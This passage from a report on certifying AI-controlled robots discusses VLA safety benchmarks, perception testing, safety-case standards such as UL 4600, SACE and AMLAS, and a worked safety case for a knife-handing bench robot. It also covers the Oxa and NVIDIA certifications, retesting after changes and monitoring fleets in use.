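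The stronger policies were safer by every measure in the comparison, although all of them were unsafe. Lyu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on good perception and control and cannot come from filters alone. This is plausible for these hazards, since a robot that brushes against a hot pan has usually moved badly. It doesn't extend to tasks that are dangerous in themselves, where HazardArena found that more capable policies did more harm. It also isn't an argument against external safeguards, since the experiments did not include any and even the best policy committed violations in 21% of episodes.

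### What a benchmark score can contribute

A bad benchmark result is often more useful to a certifier than a good one. If a policy repeatedly comes too close to hot surfaces, the company knows which fault to try to reproduce on its own robot. It can also rerun the same scenarios after each retraining to check whether the policy has become less safe.

A good result cannot establish a failure rate at the customer's site. Lyu and colleagues ran each of the 66 scenarios 50 times, for a total of 3,300 episodes, but repeated runs of a scenario are not independent evidence about new scenarios. If there had been no failures, counting by scenario would give an upper limit of 4.4% on the failure rate. That limit would hold only if the scenarios were a random sample of actual use, but the researchers composed them by hand. All the scenarios were also simulated tabletop tasks, so they do not cover the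 bench robot's wheels or the person at the bench.

Scores may not carry over from one simulator to another. Kim reports that a version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 97.65% of trials on a LIBERO task set but in none of 68 industrial scenarios in a different simulator. He takes this as evidence that academic benchmarks do not predict readiness for industry. But all seven VLAs in his comparison scored zero, which could also mean that the policies and the test setup were mismatched. Without physical trials, nobody can tell which simulator was closer to reality. An assessor should still expect a company to explain why a benchmark resembles its customers' workplaces.

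### Testing perception separately

Testing a person detector takes far less effort than testing a whole robot. Once people have labelled 3,000 images, a computer can run the detector on all of them in minutes and repeat the test after every change. The results are also easier to act on. If most of the people the detector misses are kneeling, the developers know which images to collect, whereas a collision in a full trial could have many causes.

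However, image accuracy does not directly give a rate of accidents. Suppose a detector misses people in 1% of images and the robot takes ten images a second. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing somebody in ten consecutive images would be 10⁻²⁰. But a detector that misses a person kneeling behind a crate in one image may miss them in all ten. The robot's movement also determines what its camera records next, so one mistake can take the robot to a position that the recorded test images do not cover.

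Some accidents depend on how perception and action combine. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, cite a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Its perception system misjudged the situation, and its planner began to pull over instead of staying where it was. The planner could have passed a test on its own, because pulling over is reasonable after many minor incidents. A test of perception alone would have recorded one more misclassified scene without showing what the car would do next.

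If a robot has separate modules, the company can test perception cheaply, correct its faults and save the expensive trials for testing how the modules interact. With a VLA, image tests can do little more than rule out an unsuitable encoder, so the company depends more on those trials.

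## Building the safety case and keeping it valid after changes

By this stage the company has failure rates for the protective stop, a hazard analysis and records of thousands of test handovers. A safety case uses this material to justify the decision to let people work beside the robot. It consists of claims, evidence and an argument. "The wheels stop before the robot reaches a person" is a claim, and a table of measured braking times is evidence. The argument is the set of reasons those times support the claim, for example that the engineers measured them with the heaviest load and that the scanner's zone is large enough for the longest one. Without those reasons, a reader cannot tell whether braking times from a clean laboratory floor apply to a dusty workshop.

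### What UL 4600, SACE and AMLAS require

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), usually called UL 4600, is a standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current third edition, from March 2023, added driverless trucks to the scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). According to UL, the developer must argue that the mix of analysis, simulation and driving tests is adequate for the initial vehicle and for each software update. The standard sets no minimum number of test miles.

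Under UL 4600, a safety case can cover infrastructure, services and support processes if safety depends on them. The bench robot's case should therefore cover its tool store and the routine for refilling it. The company can borrow this approach and the standard's checklists, but the standard is for vehicles and offers little guidance on handing over a knife. UL describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects developers to add to the checklists.

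An independent assessor must check the safety case but may work for the same company as the developers. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, says the assessor mostly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Experts in the development team assess the technical substance. A buyer who is told that a robot meets UL 4600 should therefore ask who assessed the technical substance.

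The University of York's SACE method applies to autonomous systems of any kind. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight stages. The current edition, version 1.1, is dated 27 July 2026 and mainly revises the last stage. The table applies the stages to the bench.

| SACE stage | What the company must show |
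|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The description of tools, people, rooms and lighting is complete and detailed enough |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The analysts have found the situations in which a decision by the robot could injure someone |
| 3. Safe operating concept | The rules for safe operation deal with all those situations |
| 4. Safety requirements | Each requirement for a subsystem preserves the intent of the rule behind it |
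| 5. Design | The design can meet the requirements, for example because a camera can see the blade |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Dangers that the design itself introduces are under control, such as a stop that traps a hand |
| 7. Operation outside the context | The robot notices when it leaves its permitted conditions, and remains safe |
| 8. Verification | Trustworthy evidence shows that the robot meets the requirements |

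At each level of the design, a developer can support a requirement with evidence from that level, break it down into requirements for the next level, or do both. Engineers can do both for the protective stop by measuring the whole stop and adding up the ratings of its subsystems. The knife requirement can't be broken down past the VLA, because nobody can write a requirement for the VLA's connector, so the support has to come from tests or proofs about the policy as a whole.

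Hawkins and colleagues also warn against vague descriptions of the operating context. If the description for an office robot mentions only "doors", it doesn't distinguish the translucent ones, which a laser sensor may not detect. Similarly, "gloves" doesn't distinguish thin gloves from thick ones at the bench. But too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

SACE starts from an existing definition of "sufficiently safe" and stops when the robot goes into use. A companion method, AMLAS, covers machine learning components. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published version 1 of *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* in February 2021. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* gives no later version number. AMLAS has six stages, which cover the component's role in the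 system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the model and its deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument, so an assessor can ask why the developers thought their training images were adequate and expect a written answer.

The worked examples for AMLAS include a wildfire detector on a satellite and a pedestrian detector for emergency braking. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) adds an object detector. People can label the correct output for components like these. The company could treat its whole VLA as one AMLAS component, but it would then need to define a safety requirement for arm movements and show that its data cover it.

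### A safety case for the bench robot

Suppose the company decides to have the robot hand over open knives instead of using closed holders. Its overall claim is that the robot is acceptably safe when it brings listed tools to the bench, indoors, for trained workers who are not wearing thick gloves. To limit the blade hazard, the company stocks a single model of knife. While the arm waits out of reach, a separate neural network, the monitor, uses a camera above the bench to check which way the knife points. If the monitor does not confirm that the handle faces the worker, the robot lays the knife on a tray.

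The figures in this outline are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The wheels stop before the robot reaches a person | A protective stop at PL d and a scanner distance of 2.34 metres | The robot brakes within 0.30 seconds on the customer's floor |
| The arm presses on nobody harder than a set limit | Rated limits on speed and force, with measurements at the gripper | Contact through a tool is no worse than contact with the gripper |
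| The approved knife is the only blade in the store | A stock list and a weekly check | Nobody adds another blade between checks |
| The policy offers the knife handle first | 2,995 randomly chosen handovers without a failure | The test conditions match the customer's |
| The monitor detects a knife pointing the wrong way | 299 staged blade-first handovers, all detected | The policy's real mistakes look like the staged ones |

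The collision assumptions are easy to check. If braking on a dusty floor takes 0.45 seconds, the required scanner distance rises from 2.34 to 2.73 metres, and the company can enlarge the zone. An assessor would also ask for force measurements with each listed tool, because a push that is harmless from a padded gripper can injure someone through the tip of a screwdriver. The assessor could test the claim about the store by putting a different knife in it and timing how long it takes anyone to notice.

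The blade tests are harder to interpret. The 2,995 clean handovers put the policy's failure rate at no more than 1 in 1,000, and the 299 detections put the monitor's at no more than 1 in 100, each with 95% confidence. Both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence. The company might multiply them to claim that at most one handover in 100,000 fails. At six handovers an hour, that would still be 6×10⁻⁵ failures per hour, 60 times the upper limit of PL d.

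Even that figure holds only if the monitor detects the policy's own mistakes as well as it detects staged ones. The tests provide no evidence of this, because the policy made no mistakes in them. If worn handles confuse both networks, the monitor may miss the same handovers that the policy gets wrong, and the limit goes back to 1 in 1,000. An assessor could ask the company to run an earlier, worse version of the policy until it offers the blade, then test the monitor on those recordings. This would be a better test than staged handovers, although the finished policy may make different mistakes.

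The VLA could also turn the knife after the monitor has approved its direction, because the monitor checks it while the arm is still out of reach and the VLA then moves the arm the rest of the way. A rated limit on the gripper's orientation during this last movement would prevent that and would not depend on recognising a blade.

Finally, the overall claim excludes thick gloves, so the company has to explain what happens when someone wears them anyway. The robot could refuse to approach, but recognising gloves would be another learned function that needs evidence. A site rule would be simpler, but the assessor would ask who enforces it. If the company cannot settle these points, it can go back to the closed holder, which replaces the claims about the policy and the monitor with a claim about a switch.

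### The certificate for Oxa's tractor

In December 2026, a driverless terminal tractor that relies on AI for safety received a certificate under the new European rules. The tractor tows trailers around ports and logistics yards and uses software from the British company Oxa. Browning (2026), in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, reports that the German certification group TÜV SÜD assessed the tractor's perception and collision avoidance functions and its cybersecurity protections. TÜV SÜD says this is the first machine it has certified in which AI performs safety functions.

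TÜV SÜD had already examined another driverless terminal tractor. In July 2025, Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025) reported that the German company Fernride had received a certification under the old Machinery Directive. TÜV SÜD (2025) described its work more modestly, as an assessment of the safety and cybersecurity concept that prepared for further steps towards CE conformity. Press reports can obscure this difference, so a buyer of any certified robot should check whether the certificate covers a concept, a type of machine or the finished product.

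Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) describes Oxa's certificate for one specified vehicle configuration under the Machinery Regulation. Oxa takes responsibility for the complete vehicle, and operators must still assess the risks at their own sites. Neither article gives a failure rate, the number of tests or the permitted speeds and weather, and neither specifies which conventional safeguards, if any, back up the AI. Oxa's *Enabling autonomy through vehicle OEM partnerships* refers to a safety assurance case "based on formal guarantees" and recognised by BSI, but outsiders cannot judge a guarantee without knowing its assumptions.

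The certificate weakens the view that AI can never perform a certified safety function, but it is much weaker evidence that a general-purpose VLA could be certified, because collision avoidance is a physical requirement and the tractor has a narrow job. Oxford University Innovation's *Oxa* describes software that the company trains and assures locally for planned, repeatable routes. The public accounts of the certificate don't cover free-form instructions or semantic hazards such as the blade.

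Oxa's *Self-driving vehicle technology for industrial autonomy* also describes fine-tuning the driving software for each new customer site. This is sensible, but a certificate for one configuration may not cover the fine-tuned software. An assessor would want to know whether the fine-tuning changes the networks that perform safety functions and, if so, how Oxa shows that the certificate still applies.

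Oxa's chief executive, Paul Newman, told Browning that from January 2027 manufacturers can no longer self-declare machinery that relies on machine learning for safety functions. For networks that stop learning before sale, his claim depends on the broad reading of "self-evolving", which is still disputed.

### NVIDIA's inspection programme

Chip maker NVIDIA runs its own inspection scheme for companies that build on Halos, its safety system for vehicles and robots. According to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, inspectors review a partner's hardware and software designs and documents against NVIDIA's safety manuals, its integration requirements and relevant standards. Depending on the product, the review can cover functional safety, insufficient performance, cybersecurity and AI safety. The review starts with checklists, moves through a series of audits that each end with a list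 of open points, and leads to a report and an inspection certificate.

The ANSI National Accreditation Board has accredited the laboratory to ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. Accreditation covers the laboratory's competence to inspect within a defined scope. It does not show that a partner's robot is safe, and NVIDIA states that final certification by an outside agency is a separate assessment.

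For the bench robot, such a certificate could support a claim that the company has connected NVIDIA's computer and safety software correctly. An assessor should treat it as evidence from a supplier, because NVIDIA sells the products whose integration it inspects. The certificate covers only the product and requirements inspected, so one for the computer would be no evidence that the robot can hand over a knife safely.

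### What reopens a safety case

Evidence describes a particular robot in particular conditions. A change can invalidate it even if the new version performs better on average.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that may stay valid |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning | All tests of the policy's behaviour | The protective stop's rating and distances, if speed, mass and number of stops stay within their limits |
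| Compression, or a different computer for the policy | Behaviour tests and response times | The hazard analysis and the review of the training data |
| New gripper | Force measurements and handover tests, and braking times if it is heavier | The scanner's failure rate |
| New body | Behaviour tests, most physical measurements and much of the hazard analysis | Data sheets for safety components that the company reuses within their limits |
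| New site | The match between test conditions and use, the scanner layout and braking on the floor | Component ratings, and behaviour tests for conditions that have not changed |
| New tool or task | The list of permitted tasks and the hazard analysis for it | Tests of old tasks, if the weights and the scenes are the same |

Developers may overlook compression because they see it as a technical step after training, but in the experiments with VLA-Forget, unwanted behaviour partly returned when the weights were stored with fewer bits. A new tool can also affect old tasks, even if the weights stay the same. For example, if a red screwdriver now lies beside the knife, the robot receives every request for a knife in a new scene.

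Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind introduced on 30 July 2026, makes it unusually easy to switch robot bodies. Reichwein (2026), in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, describes one set of weights that drives three robots: an Apollo 2 humanoid, the same humanoid with different hands, and a fixed two-armed robot. A version that runs on the robot can adapt to a new body with a few hours of data. The model card does not cover the risks of mobile platforms, so a company that puts the model on a wheeled robot has to produce its own evidence about those risks.

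Reichwein, who founded a company in this field, argues that a policy's qualification on one robot body does not carry over to another, even though its weights do. A different hand changes how hard the robot can grip and where it can trap a finger, which affects the guards and the timing of the emergency stop. The amount of testing supports his concern. At two minutes each, 2,995 handovers take one robot about 100 hours, far longer than adapting the policy. Three bodies would need 300 hours, because dividing the handovers among them would leave about 1,000 each, and 1,000 clean handovers show only that a body's failure rate is below about 0.3%.

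Some parts of a safety case can carry over to another robot, such as a scanner's failure rate or a review of the training recordings, so he goes too far in claiming that none of it does. The company has to show that the assumptions behind each part still hold, which may take an hour for the scanner and weeks for the handover.

Reichwein also wants the component that blocks a dangerous movement to have fixed limits and interpret nothing. The scanner and the closed holder meet this rule, but it would exclude the monitor above the bench, which has to recognise a blade. The rule is good where a physical substitute exists, but otherwise following it means giving up the task.

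A customer or anyone else who changes the robot may also take on the manufacturer's legal obligations. Under the Machinery Regulation, this happens when the change is a "substantial modification", which can include a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require further protective measures. The definition includes digital changes, so a factory that fine-tunes the VLA on its own recordings should check whether it has made a substantial modification before using the fine-tuned model.

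### Deciding what to retest

A company can decide what to retest after a change by linking every result to the conditions that produced it:

1. For each piece of evidence, record the weights, computer, gripper, tools and operating conditions, using a checksum to identify the weights.
2. Compare the proposed change with those records, and suspend every result whose conditions no longer match.
3. Return to the hazard analysis and look for new hazards and new causes of old ones.
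4. For each suspended result, either write an argument for why it still holds or repeat the test.
5. Rerun every scenario that has ever caused a failure, to catch old faults early.
6. Issue a new version of the safety case, and inform the notified body if a certificate covers the changed part.

Suppose the company fine-tunes the VLA to handle a new spanner. The scanner's rating stays valid, but the engineers have to check that the robot does not trigger more protective stops than before. All 2,995 knife handovers no longer count as evidence, even though nobody meant to change how the robot handles knives. Repeating them takes about ten hours with ten robots. A quick check of 299 handovers could expose a bad fault but would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. The monitor's weights have not changed, so its results with staged handovers remain valid, but the company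 must check again whether the monitor detects the new policy's mistakes.

A modular design can limit retesting to one part. In the earlier example of a robot with separate modules, the requirements together guaranteed a distance of 35 centimetres from a person standing still. If a new perception module is accurate to within 15 centimetres instead of 10, the engineers test that module and recalculate the guaranteed distance as 30 centimetres. They do not have to test the planner and controller again for this claim.

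This works only if the interface requirements include everything the other modules depend on. Suppose the new perception module meets the original 10-centimetre limit but outputs its list a tenth of a second later. At 1 metre per second, the robot moves 10 centimetres in that time, so the distance could shrink from 35 to 25 centimetres. Every module would still pass its test, because nobody wrote a time limit into the requirement. The company should therefore run some trials of the whole robot after every change, even when the argument limits the main retesting to one module.

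This approach can also fail when parts are trained together. If the planner uses features from the same network as the perception module, updating that network changes both. A VLA is an extreme case, since one fine-tuning run can alter the encoder, connector, backbone and action head. Developers could freeze most of the weights and train only the action head, but they would still have to retest all the robot's movements, because the action head produces every one. FEARL is an exception, because developers can retrain its large controller without repeating the proof for the small safety module.

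### Monitoring robots in use

Some assumptions in the safety case concern customers' workplaces, so the company can check them fully only after the sale. SCSWG's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems* (2026) covers the whole life of systems whose behaviour cannot be explained by examining their components. For the bench robot, useful records include the number of protective stops, the tools in the store, the software version and every handover the monitor rejects.

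A fleet tests the company's claims quickly. If 100 robots each make six handovers an hour for eight hours, they make 4,800 a day, more than the entire test before sale. At the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000, the policy could offer the blade about five times a day. The company would learn of the cases that the monitor catches, but a worker who carefully takes a badly presented knife may not report it. People should therefore review a random sample of the recordings, including handovers that the monitor approved, while protecting the workers' privacy.

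One blade-first handover does not prove that the rate exceeds 1 in 1,000, but the company should act before it has enough data to tell, because every robot with the same weights may repeat the mistake in similar conditions. It can switch the fleet to tray delivery while engineers reproduce the event, find out which assumption was wrong and add the scenario to the tests. If the worker was wearing thick gloves, for example, the site rule failed, whether or not the policy would have passed with thin ones.

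The law already requires some of the records. Under the Machinery Regulation, control systems must log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, and keep this log for five years after each upload. Learned systems covered by the rules for self-evolving behaviour must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. The AI requirements due by August 2028 must add duties on monitoring and on reporting serious incidents.

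Rules for road vehicles are more developed. The European Union requires makers of fully automated vehicles to have a safety management system and to report specified data from vehicles in use to the approval authorities. According to UL Standards & Engagement, the third edition of UL 4600 added requirements for the safety case after an incident. A robot company can adopt the same practice before any law requires it. Its safety case can name the events that suspend a claim and the person who can take the fleet out of service.
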